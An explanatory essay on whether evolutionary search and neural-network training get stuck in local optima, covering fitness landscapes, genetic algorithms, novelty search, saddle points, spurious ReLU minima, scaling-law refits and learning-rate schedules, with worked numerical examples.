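*Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) builds a long uphill path in stages. The landscape starts with one digit, and each stage adds a block of four more. To get through a stage, the search makes nine changes in the new block and has to climb the whole previous landscape twice. If T(n) is the number of steps after n stages, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 9. Starting from T(0) = 1, this gives T(n) = 10·2ⁿ − 9. With 30 stages, a string of 121 digits has an uphill path of more than ten billion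 steps.

In both of these constructions, one particular path is long, and a better rule for choosing steps might avoid it. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, built a family of landscapes in which every uphill path from a certain starting point is exponentially long. Any search that starts there and accepts only improvements is therefore slow, whatever rule it uses. The difficulty comes from the restriction to small uphill steps, since algorithms that directly exploit the landscapes' simple structure can find the global optimum efficiently.

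Many landscapes are much easier to search. If each of the n digits has a preferred value regardless of the others, a search reaches the peak in at most n steps. If the interactions between digits form a tree, with no loops, Kaznatcheev and Volgering give a limit of n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for n = 100. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez identified a broader class of landscapes with one peak, on which choosing a random improving step is fast but always choosing the best one can take exponentially long, because the step with the largest immediate gain can lead onto a much longer path.

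These proofs cover worst cases, and nobody has shown that the genomes of real organisms have this structure. Lenski's results fit the idea that evolution is still far from any peak, but rare mutations could also explain a slow, continuing rise in fitness. In either case, an organism that evolution is still improving is not at a local optimum, even if it is far from the best design.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

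A genetic algorithm is a computer search that borrows selection, mutation and sexual recombination from biology. Engineers have used them to design machine parts, schedules and neural network architectures. The program keeps a population of candidates, each represented as a string, such as a list of settings or a row of zeros and ones.

Suppose the population has four strings of six digits, and the score is the number of ones.

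1. **Scoring.** The program scores 110100 (3), 001011 (3), 100000 (1) and 011110 (4).
2. **Selection.** It draws two strings at random and keeps the better one as a parent, and it does this four times. Say the parents are 011110, 110100, 011110 again, and 001011. The weakest string has no offspring.
3. **Crossover.** It pairs the parents, cuts both strings after the third digit and swaps the ends. The first pair, 011110 and 110100, produces 011100 and 110110. The second pair, 011110 and 001011, produces 011011 and 001110.
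4. **Mutation.** It flips each digit with a small probability. Say this changes only the last digit of 110110, which becomes 110111.
5. **Replacement.** The four offspring, with scores of 3, 5, 4 and 3, become the new population.

The average score has risen from 2.75 to 3.75, and the best from 4 to 5. The program then repeats the cycle until it runs out of time or finds a good enough string.

Crossover can make larger jumps than mutation. The offspring 110110 differs from its parent 011110 in two digits, and with longer strings the difference can be much larger. But as the strings in the population become more alike, the jumps get smaller and crossover can reach fewer strings. If both parents are identical, crossover gives back the same string. Once every string has a 0 in the first position, crossover cannot restore the 1.

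Selection makes this happen quickly. In step 2, a drawn string becomes a parent unless a better one is in the same draw. If one string is better than all the others, and we ignore crossover and mutation, each generation squares the others' share of the population. In a population of 250, their share starts at 249/250, and after eleven generations the best string has almost certainly replaced them all. If the best string at the start was on a low peak, the whole population is now on that peak. This is premature convergence, a loss of variety before the search has found the good regions.

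Programmers have many ways to delay convergence on a local optimum. In fitness sharing, similar candidates compete mainly with each other, which leaves room for unusual ones. Another method limits competition to candidates of about the same genetic age, so newcomers have time to improve. Simulated annealing, which keeps a single candidate, sometimes accepts a worse score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, review these methods and argue that they share a weakness because they all still use the objective to judge which direction is promising.

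### Deceptive objectives and the search for novelty

An objective is deceptive if following it leads away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley illustrate this with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. You have to push them together first to get free, so a search that rewards only the distance between the fingers would never find the solution.

In their main experiment, a small neural network controlled a simulated robot in a maze. It used six sensors that measured the distance to walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. An evolutionary method called NEAT searched for good networks, starting with simple ones and adding connections over time. In the ordinary version, the score was a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal. The mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot could score well by stopping in one.

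In the other version, called novelty search, the score ignored the goal. The program recorded where each robot ended up and rewarded robots that finished far from where others had finished. The formula was

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k closest end points in the current population and in an archive of past robots that were novel in their time. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal only to know when to stop. As a control, the researchers also ran NEAT with random scores. Each run had up to 250,000 robots to try.

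| Score | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs solved | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not reported |

The search for closeness solved the medium maze every time but needed about three times as many trials as novelty search, averaging 56,334 against 18,274. On the hard maze, it did no better than random selection. All versions used the same robots and the same ways of changing them, so the search for closeness could have found the network that solved the maze, but its score steered it away from that network.

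This is a clear example of a search getting trapped in a local optimum, because it ended in a dead end when a much better solution was available. The objective ranked the right solution highest, since a robot standing on the goal would have the best possible score for closeness. Changing the score can remove such a trap, and so can adding a new kind of move.

With two outer walls removed, the robots could drive off into empty space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search therefore needs a space of behaviours in which the easy ways of being different run out. The researchers had also designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so the 39-to-3 result doesn't show how often ordinary objectives mislead a search.

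In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published a method that keeps both variety and a score, called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a few features in which solutions should differ, such as a walking robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. The program fills some cells with random candidates and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy the candidate in it.
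2. Change the copy slightly, or combine it with a candidate from another cell.
3. Test the new candidate, recording its score and its features.
4. Find the cell that matches its features. If the cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score, put the new candidate there. Otherwise discard it.

A candidate competes only with others in its own cell. A tall, heavy robot that walks badly therefore stays in the grid even if a short, light one walks much better. Its descendants may eventually be the best of all, and they may also land in another cell and improve the robots there. In an ordinary genetic algorithm, the bad walker would probably disappear within a few generations. Some recent systems in which language models rewrite programs keep similar archives for the same reason.

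MAP-Elites has to use trials to fill cells that may never lead to a better design, and the number of cells grows quickly as features are added. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. The user also has to guess which features matter. If the intermediate steps toward a great design are distinctive only in ways the grid does not record, MAP-Elites will discard them, like any other search that keeps only the better score.

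### When natural selection moves like gradient descent

Elmore claims that natural selection and gradient descent are basically the same process. If this is right, we could apply the lessons of biology directly to neural networks. For the details, Elmore refers to Oly Sourbut, who worked out conditions under which the two are equivalent.

In a simple model of evolution, a genome x is made of continuous numbers, like the weights of a network, and the fitness function f does not change. A parent has two offspring, x + δ₁ and x + δ₂, where the mutations δ₁ and δ₂ are tiny and equally likely to point in any direction. One offspring becomes the next parent, and the fitter one has a somewhat better chance. Because the mutations are tiny, the difference in fitness is close to ∇f · (δ₁ − δ₂), where ∇f is the gradient of fitness. The probability that the first offspring becomes the next parent is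 then about ½ + c ∇f · (δ₁ − δ₂), where c is a constant that measures the strength of selection.

Averaged over all possible mutations, the random parts cancel, and the expected step is 2cs²∇f, where s² is the variance of each component of a mutation. So the population moves, on average, in the direction that raises fitness fastest, and it moves further when the slope is steeper. Gradient descent takes the same step on a loss, with the sign reversed. If the fitter offspring always wins, the average direction stays the same but the step's length no longer depends on the slope, so even in this simple case the match with gradient descent depends on how selection works.

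The match between natural selection and gradient descent also holds only on average. A random direction in a million-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.001, so nearly all of a single mutation is noise. Gradient descent's steps are noisy too, because each batch contains only some of the training data. But gradient descent computes a slope for every weight, so it gets far more information from one step than natural selection gets from one death.

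The assumptions leave out much of real evolution. DNA has discrete letters, and a single mutation can have a large effect. Genomes can grow, as when a gene is duplicated. Fitness changes with the climate and with what other organisms do, which makes evolution more like training a game-playing program against copies of itself. Large populations carry many mutations at once, and sex combines them. Sourbut's argument can be extended to populations that mix their genes thoroughly, provided that mutations remain tiny and fitness does not depend on the rest of the population. It does not cover a species that splits into two.

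Plain gradient descent leaves out several features of evolution by natural selection that help a population leave a local peak. A large mutation can jump across a valley, a change in the environment can turn a peak into a slope, and separate populations can explore different regions. On the same landscape, plain gradient descent would therefore have fewer ways to escape a local peak than natural selection does.

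But natural selection and gradient descent search different landscapes. In the DHFR experiment, a variant had at most 27 neighbours, and it was a peak if all of them were less fit. A network with a billion weights can change in a billion independent directions, and it is at a local optimum only if no combination of small changes to those weights improves it. Even where the two processes make the same moves, we can't infer from evidence about peaks in genomes how many peaks a network has or how good they are.

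## Gradient descent on network weights

Write w for the list of a network's weights, L(w) for the loss and ∇L(w) for the gradient. One step of gradient descent is then

w ← w − η∇L(w)

where the learning rate η is a small positive number. With η = 0.1, a weight with a slope of 3 goes down by 0.3, and a weight with a slope of −0.5 goes up by 0.05. Because each batch gives only an estimate of the slopes, the usual name for the method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Apart from this noise, small steps only go downhill, and the weights stop moving wherever every slope is zero.

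Many researchers once expected networks to get stuck for this reason. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) describe the common belief that a network's loss has many local minima much worse than the global one in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. Kawaguchi (2016) writes in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that such worries played a major role in shrinking the field. Many researchers preferred models with a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl, so every local minimum is global. The fear faded mainly because large networks trained well in practice. The theory that tries to explain this came later, and most of it covers networks far simpler than those in use.

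### A saddle that looks like a trap

The smallest two-layer network has one weight in each layer. Given an input of 1, it outputs w₁w₂, and if the target is 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The slopes are (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ for the first weight and (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁ for the second. Both are zero where w₁w₂ = 1, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0. Both are also zero at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the loss is ½.

The origin is a saddle point, and every minimum of this loss is global. At a short distance s from the origin along the diagonal w₁ = w₂, the loss is ½(s²/2 − 1)², or about ½ − s²/2, so its curvature is −1. Along w₁ = −w₂, the loss is ½(s²/2 + 1)², or about ½ + s²/2, so its curvature is +1. With small steps, gradient descent reaches the origin only if it starts exactly on the line w₁ = −w₂, and a random start has zero probability of being on that line.

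Training that starts near the saddle can still take a while to leave it. Suppose both weights start at 0.001 and η is 0.1. At first each step makes the weights only 10% larger, and after 48 steps the loss has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.49. Forty steps later it is below 0.001. Someone who saw only the first 48 steps might well mistake the saddle for a poor local minimum.

### Zero slopes in many dimensions

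A point with zero slope is not a minimum if the loss curves downward in even one direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, such a point would be a minimum with probability 2⁻ᴺ in a network with N weights. That is one in four for two weights and about one in 10³⁰ for a hundred.

The curvatures of a real loss in different directions are not independent, so Dauphin and colleagues rely on a result that the physicists Bray and Dean derived in 2007 for random smooth functions. Among points with zero slope, those with a high error nearly always have many downward directions. The share of downward directions shrinks as the error falls and reaches zero only close to the lowest error. These functions have local minima, but almost all are nearly as good as the global minimum. In the most rugged NK landscape, by contrast, values do not change smoothly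 and most peaks are poor.

A network's loss is not a random function, so Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images. They found points of zero slope with Newton's method, which converges to saddles as well as minima. As predicted, the points with higher error had a larger share of downward directions. The curvature was also close to zero in many directions, so the loss is nearly flat around these points and gradient descent can only leave them slowly.

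For a frontier model, this argument makes it plausible that a point with zero slope and a high loss would be a saddle. It is not a proof, because nobody has shown that a large language model's loss has the statistics of a random function, and the experiment covered only the points that Newton's method found in one small network.

### What the theorems assume

Kawaguchi proved a stronger result for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. With squared error as the loss and mild conditions on the data, every local minimum is global and every other point of zero slope is a saddle, whatever the depth and width. The loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² is the smallest example. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends this guarantee to any convex, differentiable loss, provided that the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input layer or the output layer.

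However, depth makes some saddles harder to escape. With three layers of weights, the loss becomes ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², and at the origin both the slope and the curvature are zero in every direction. The loss still falls if all three weights increase together, so the origin is a saddle, but the slope near it is almost zero. If each weight starts at 0.001, gradient descent with η = 0.1 takes about 10,000 steps to escape, compared with fewer than 90 for the two-layer version.

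A stack of linear layers can compute only linear functions, which is not enough for a language model, so networks usually apply a simple non-linear operation between layers. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with 0. Kawaguchi extended the theorem to ReLU networks by assuming that whether a path through the network is active does not depend on the input. In a real network it does, and this dependence is what lets the network compute non-linear functions. The linear theorem therefore shows that a non-convex loss need not have bad minima, but it gives no guarantee for a frontier model.

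A second small example shows how ReLUs can trap gradient descent. The network adds up the outputs of k ReLUs that each receive the input 1, and its loss is ½(Σ max(0, wᵢ) − 1)². A unit with a negative weight outputs 0, and still does after a small change to the weight, so the loss has zero slope with respect to that weight. If every weight starts negative, gradient descent changes none of them and the network keeps outputting 0, but if at least one starts positive, small steps bring the sum of the outputs to 1.

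When both signs are equally likely, the chance that all k units start with negative weights is 2⁻ᵏ, which is 50% for one unit and about 0.1% for ten. One unit would be enough for the task, but the extra units make the trap rare, though they don't remove it. The trap also depends on the data. If the training set included the input −1, a unit with a negative weight would be active on that example and could start to learn.

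Some proofs guarantee this effect of width for very wide networks. In one simple proof, there are m training examples and the last hidden layer has n units. The matrix H holds the units' outputs, with one row per example, and v holds the weights that combine them into the final output. With squared error, the loss is ½‖Hv − y‖², where y lists the targets, and its slopes with respect to v are Hᵀ(Hv − y). If the rows of H are linearly independent, which requires n ≥ m, these slopes are all zero only when Hv = y. The loss is then zero, so any such point where training stops is a global minimum. The condition fails at the all-negative start of the ReLU example, because every hidden output there is 0.

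This proof applies only if one layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. Even the modest training runs of Yamaguchi and colleagues used 21 billion tokens, and no language model has a layer with close to 21 billion units. Other proofs let the width go to infinity. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) point out in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* that these proofs offer little guidance on how wide a real network has to be. They are evidence that width helps, but a developer can't use them to certify a particular model.

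### Small networks with proven traps

Safran and Shamir (2017) showed in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that local minima that are not global exist even in a very favourable setting. A student network is trained to match a teacher network of the same form, which adds up the outputs of k ReLUs. The inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve, and the weight vectors of the teacher's units are at right angles to each other. The student can match the teacher exactly, so the lowest possible loss is zero.

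Safran and Shamir began their proof by running ordinary gradient descent until the slopes were almost zero, then picked out the runs in which the loss was still clearly above zero. They used a computer, with guaranteed bounds on rounding errors, to check that the loss curved upward in every direction at the final point. This let them show that the loss was higher everywhere on a tiny sphere around that point, so there had to be a local minimum inside the sphere. The method worked for every k from 6 to 20.

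Gradient descent ended in such minima more often as the networks grew. Of a thousand random starts at each size, 0.3% ended in one for k = 6, 34.6% for k = 10 and 94% for k = 20. In the minimum for k = 6, five of the student's units each nearly match a unit of the teacher, and the sixth points away from the one it should match. The other five have turned slightly to compensate, so any small change to the sixth unit increases the loss.

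These results refute any general claim that the losses of ReLU networks have no bad minima. At k = 20, however, the trapped runs came close to an exact solution, with an average loss of 0.033. A network that ignored its input and always gave the average output would have a loss of about 3.4, so the trapped networks had removed about 99% of that error.

Extra units made a large difference. With one more unit than the teacher, only 0.1% of runs were trapped for k = 10, but 49.1% still were for k = 19. Safran and Shamir found no traps with two or more extra units in networks of up to 20 units. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves part of this pattern by showing that one or two extra units can turn whole families of bad minima into saddles. A new unit adds directions in which the weights can move, and one of those may lead downhill. The longer jumps in the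 row of eleven positions work in the same way.

Huang and colleagues have since sorted the minima into classes by how many of the student's units point the wrong way. They simulated training from 10,000 random starts with a 17-unit teacher.

| Units pointing the wrong way | No extra units | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% of runs | 59.29% | 99.63% |
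| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra unit removed the simplest kind of trap, but slightly more runs ended in the minima with four wrong units. Some of the surviving traps exist only in the wider network. Extra width therefore changes which minima attract training without removing them all at once. The exact shares are less certain than they look. With one extra unit, nearly a fifth of the runs ended in none of these classes, and a comparison of training methods in the same paper gives 77.5% instead of 99.63% for plain gradient descent with two extra units.

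A student's "extra" units are those beyond the number in its teacher. Language models are far wider than these students, but no network of known size produced human-written text, so nobody can count how many extra units a language model has.

### Hard problems for every training method

The oldest theoretical case for pessimism applies to all training methods, including gradient descent. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit. All three are threshold units, which output yes or no depending on whether a weighted sum of their inputs passes a limit. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether some setting of the weights gets every training example right is NP-complete, like the travelling salesman problem. No known method solves all large instances of any NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast method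 for one such problem would give fast methods for all of them.

Their proof turns a known hard problem, set splitting, into training data. The task is to divide some items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. Suppose the items are 1, 2 and 3, and the listed subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The training examples are then these:

- (0,0,0), (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), for which the right answer is yes. The last two represent the listed subsets.
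- (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), for which the right answer is no. Each represents one item.

Each hidden unit defines a plane in the input space, and the network outputs yes only for points on the same side of both planes as (0,0,0). Each item's point must be labeled no, so at least one plane must separate it from (0,0,0), and that plane determines the item's group. If one plane separated both (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) from (0,0,0), it would also separate their sum, (1,1,0), which must be labeled yes. So items 1 and 2 end up in different groups, as do items 2 and 3. Six further examples, in three added dimensions, rule out other ways of combining the hidden units. A program that could always find fitting weights quickly could therefore also split sets quickly.

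Training is also computationally hard for networks with modern units. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proved that training two-layer ReLU networks is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even when each input consists of only two numbers. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) lists a similar result by Goel and colleagues for a single ReLU.

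So unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, no fast training program can find the global optimum for every network and every dataset. But these theorems cover the worst case, and their hard datasets are built from puzzles chosen for being hard. We can't tell from them whether ordinary text is such a case, or how far from the optimum an ordinary run ends. They also hold the network fixed. Blum and Rivest note that a different network or a different encoding of the inputs might make the same examples easy. Enlarging the model also makes the problem easier in one of their examples, where training a variant of their network is NP-complete, but a single unit could learn the same examples efficiently if it also received the products of all pairs of inputs.

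### Low-loss paths between solutions

Rearranging the hidden units of a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, so a single solution has millions of equally good copies. A large number of minima therefore doesn't imply that many of them are bad. The minima may also be connected, because researchers can often join two trained networks by a path through the space of weights along which the loss stays low, a property called mode connectivity.

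The two-weight loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has this property in part. The solutions (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss. Halfway along the straight line between them, at (1.25, 1.25), the loss is about 0.16, but it stays at zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. No such path joins (1, 1) to (−1, −1), because any route between them crosses a point where one of the weights is 0 and the loss is ½.

A second hidden unit removes this barrier. The output becomes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, where a and b are the weights into and out of each unit. If the first pair starts at (1, 1) and the second at (0, 0), the first can shrink to zero while the second grows. The first pair can then grow again with both weights negative, reaching (−1, −1) as the second shrinks back to zero. The sum can stay at 1 throughout, which keeps the loss at zero.

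Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues both argued in 2018 that low paths connect the minima of larger networks. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, looked at how this depends on the training method. They trained four kinds of small network on images of handwritten digits, starting each from 75 random points and keeping the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. To connect two solutions u and v, they used paths of the form

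tu + (1 − t)v + Σ bₙ sin(nπt)

where t runs from 0 to 1 and the sum has ten terms. The sine terms bend the path but are zero at both ends. An optimiser adjusted the coefficients bₙ to lower the loss along the way, and the highest loss on the path measured the barrier.

In three of the four kinds of network, solutions from SGD had lower barriers between them than solutions from a quasi-Newton method, which also uses estimates of curvature. The quasi-Newton method found deeper minima than SGD did, so SGD did not reach the lowest training loss available. This did not make SGD worse on new images, because the deeper solutions had overfitted. When Yu and Morozov picked the point in each run with the lowest loss on new images, the two methods did about equally well.

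Researchers don't agree on why such paths exist. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, finds mode connectivity both more general and more complex than expected, and argues that common theories don't explain it. We can also conclude only a limited amount about frontier models from mode connectivity. If low-loss paths join the solutions of separate runs, those solutions are parts of one valley, and the loss depends little on which part a run reaches. But the networks along the valley may still behave differently, and a much deeper valley could exist elsewhere.

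### When training fails: physics-informed networks

Some current networks, such as physics-informed networks, are often hard to train. An engineer who wants the temperature along a rod can train a network u(x) to satisfy the equation u″(x) + f(x) = 0, where f describes the heating. The loss is ½∫(u″ + f)² dx, which measures how badly the network violates the equation, so training may need no measured data. Further terms usually penalise wrong values at the ends of the rod.

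In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) examined the landscapes for one problem of this kind and one about the stretching of an elastic material. The landscapes appeared smooth and convex near the solutions, which is some evidence against bad local minima, an obvious explanation for the difficulties. However, both test problems were simple, and the boundary values were built into the network, which removed the extra penalty terms. Harder problems may still have bad local minima.

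Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard review earlier studies that point to other causes. Networks learn rapid oscillations much more slowly than gradual changes, so they can fail to fit even a curve in one variable. Different terms of the loss can improve at very different rates. Many of these landscapes are also ill-conditioned, meaning far steeper in some directions than in others.

Ill-conditioning can slow gradient descent even when the loss has only one minimum. Take the loss ½(10,000a² + b²), whose minimum is at a = b = 0. If the learning rate η is larger than 0.0002, each step overshoots a = 0 by more than the last, and the loss grows without bound. With η = 0.0001, a reaches zero in one step, but b shrinks by only 0.01% per step and needs about 23,000 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. After 1,000 steps, b would still be at about 90% of its starting value, and the loss curve would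 look flat even though the run is not stuck in a local minimum.

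## How large language model training runs end

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. It usually ends because the developers have spent the compute they set aside for it. Many runs follow a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve. As Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, the shape of that curve depends on the total number of steps, so developers have to set the total in advance. By the end of such a run, the steps are so small that the weights nearly stop moving, whether or not the slope of the loss has reached zero.

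### What further training would gain

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, the second is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that run the third term is about 0.163, and twice as much data would cut it to about 0.134. By this formula, Chinchilla's loss was still falling when training stopped.

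The 2022 constants are now of historical interest, because Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found them to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

| Training tokens for a 70-billion-weight model | Data term, 2022 fit | Data term, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
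| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| 2.8 trillion | 0.134 | 0.058 |
| 14 trillion | 0.086 | 0.032 |

The correction more than halves the data term, but doubling the data still lowers the loss by about 0.017. The probability the model assigns to the correct next token therefore rises by about 1.7% on average (geometric mean), which is a small gain for twice the compute.

Developers therefore have a good reason to stop while the loss is still falling, and a "compute-optimal" run stops well before its weights reach an optimum. According to the corrected fit, 1% more data or 1% more weights would lower Chinchilla's loss by almost exactly the same amount, about 0.00028, and either would add about 1% to the compute. Training a smaller model for longer with the same total compute would have given a higher loss, because the smaller size would have raised the loss more than the extra data lowered it.

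The faulty fit was itself a search that stopped early. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which runs a local optimiser from every point on a grid of starting values (4,500 points for the five constants in this formula) and keeps the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over their training runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the optimiser stopped too soon. Trying other starting points didn't help because the same stopping rule applied to each one. The team also repeated the fit on resampled data to estimate the uncertainty in the constants. These fits barely moved from their starting values, so they agreed closely, and the reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

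Later work has also questioned the formula and how researchers fit it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits the Chinchilla data and gets different constants depending on whether it measures errors in the loss or in its logarithm. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which more than halved the error in extrapolating to more data on one large set of runs. The second decimal place of the data term is therefore not very reliable. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens are also already beyond the range of the original runs.

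Many developers now train well past the compute-optimal point because a smaller model costs less to run. If a 70-billion-weight model were trained on fifty times as much text as Chinchilla, the corrected data term would fall to about 0.018, and doubling the text from there would lower it by only about 0.004. Such a run would end much closer to the point where its loss stops falling.

There is some direct evidence from small models that training past this point still helps. Van der Wal and colleagues studied fifty runs, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. For the largest models, with 410 million weights, this was about 36 times the compute-optimal amount, and benchmark scores kept improving after the compute-optimal point. The smaller models were less consistent, and their accuracy dropped for part of the run. Van der Wal and colleagues link the drop to a known weakness of small language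 models, whose internal representations have too few dimensions to choose well among a whole vocabulary.

### A river in a valley

Some developers avoid fixing the length of a run in advance by holding the learning rate constant for most of it and lowering it quickly at the end. The loss stays higher than in a run with a cosine schedule for a long time, then drops sharply as the learning rate falls, often to a lower final value. To explain this, Wen and colleagues propose that the loss landscape resembles a valley with steep sides and a river that descends gently along the bottom. Noise from the random batches keeps pushing the weights up the sides, which raises the loss and hides their progress downstream.

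A two-weight example shows the effect. Let the loss be ½x² − 0.1y, so the river is the line x = 0 and runs downhill as y increases. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 10 disturbs the slope in x at every step, and training starts at x = y = 0, where the loss is 0. The average loss is then as follows:

| Learning rate | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 0.15 | −0.7 |
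| 0.1 throughout | 1.6 | −7.4 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 for the last 300 of 10,000 steps | 1.6 | −9.5 |

After 1,000 steps the higher learning rate looks worse, although it has moved the weights ten times further along the river. Lowering the rate at the end lets x settle, and the loss drops by more than 2 within 300 steps. This landscape has no minimum, so a local optimum can't explain either the high loss in the middle of the run or the settling at the end.

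Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They measured the loss along the straight line between two copies of the model saved during the constant-rate phase, after 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss was lower in the middle than at either end, as it would be if the copies sat on opposite sides of a valley. When they lowered the learning rate over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the line from the 20-billion-token copy to the resulting model. Both results fit the valley picture, though two lines are too few to establish the overall shape of a space with 124 million dimensions.

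The loss may be valley-shaped because some words in the text are easier to predict than others. Wen and colleagues built a toy language in which the model has to guess a person's name from their city. They proved that, at the best weights, the total curvature of a city's part of the loss is 1 − Σpⱼ², where pⱼ is the share of residents with name j. If 99% of residents share one name and 1% have another, the curvature is about 0.02. If four names are equally common, it is 0.75. Predictable facts therefore correspond to flat directions, where large steps are useful. Open-ended word choices correspond to steep directions, where large steps overshoot. In the toy language, the constant-rate phase mostly learned the predictable names, and the final phase improved the probabilities for the uncertain ones.

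Wen and colleagues also tested whether finished runs were stuck by training them further. They took models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights that had completed the final drop in learning rate, raised the rate again and resumed training. One such run produced finished models at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens that performed about as well as separate cosine runs tuned for each length, so the run had not been stuck at the first two stopping points. Earlier researchers had found that cosine runs are harder to resume, because they lose performance that takes a lot of further training to recover. Wen and colleagues suspect that the long period at low learning rates does some damage, which would be a mild form of path dependence.

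### The edge of stability

The step size η also limits where gradient descent can settle. On the loss ½λx², which has curvature λ, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is greater than 2, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. Plain gradient descent can therefore settle at a minimum only if the largest curvature in any direction, known as the sharpness, is below 2/η, no matter how low the loss is there.

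In 2021 Cohen and colleagues reported that the sharpness of small networks tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, then stays near that value. They called this the edge of stability. At this stage, the network's weights oscillate along the steepest directions while its loss continues to fall over longer periods.

Language models seem to begin differently. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss landscape around models during training. They mainly used two models of the LLaMA-2 design, with 93 and 170 million weights, and repeated some tests on a 124-million-weight GPT-2 and on LLaMA-2 models of up to 530 million. Sharpness jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. When the team raised the learning rate to its peak within only 16 steps, the loss spiked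 and then stayed on a plateau for a while. The steps were too large for such a sharp region, and even a step that barely satisfies the 2/η limit is guaranteed almost no progress. Such a plateau could easily be mistaken for a local optimum, but raising the learning rate more slowly avoids it.

Later in training, the noise in the gradient mattered most. Its strength depends on η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. Larger batches reduce the noise by averaging over more examples. Zhou and colleagues trained the 170-million-weight model for 20,480 steps with batches of 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens. Runs with large batches ended in deeper basins, and runs with small batches ended in wider ones.

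In their theory, the long-run probability that the weights are in a particular basin is proportional to exp(−F/τ), where τ is the noise level and F = L + (τ/2) log det H. L is the loss at the bottom of the basin, and det H, the product of the curvatures there, is larger for narrower basins. Suppose one basin is deeper than another by 0.1 but has a det H 100 times larger. At τ = 0.1, the wide basin is about 3.7 times as likely as the deep one. At τ = 0.01, the deep basin is about 2,200 times as likely as the wide one. The theory assumes infinitely small steps and enough time to reach a balance between basins, so it doesn't predict how often a run of limited length ends in the deeper one.

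When progress slowed in their experiments, Zhou and colleagues made the batch four times larger, and the loss fell to a clearly lower level. The slowdown was therefore due to noise, and the weights were not trapped. The timing of the increase did not affect the final curve, provided the run then had enough steps. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or dividing the learning rate by 4 and multiplying the batch size by 4 gave nearly identical curves, as the theory predicts when the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) is the same.

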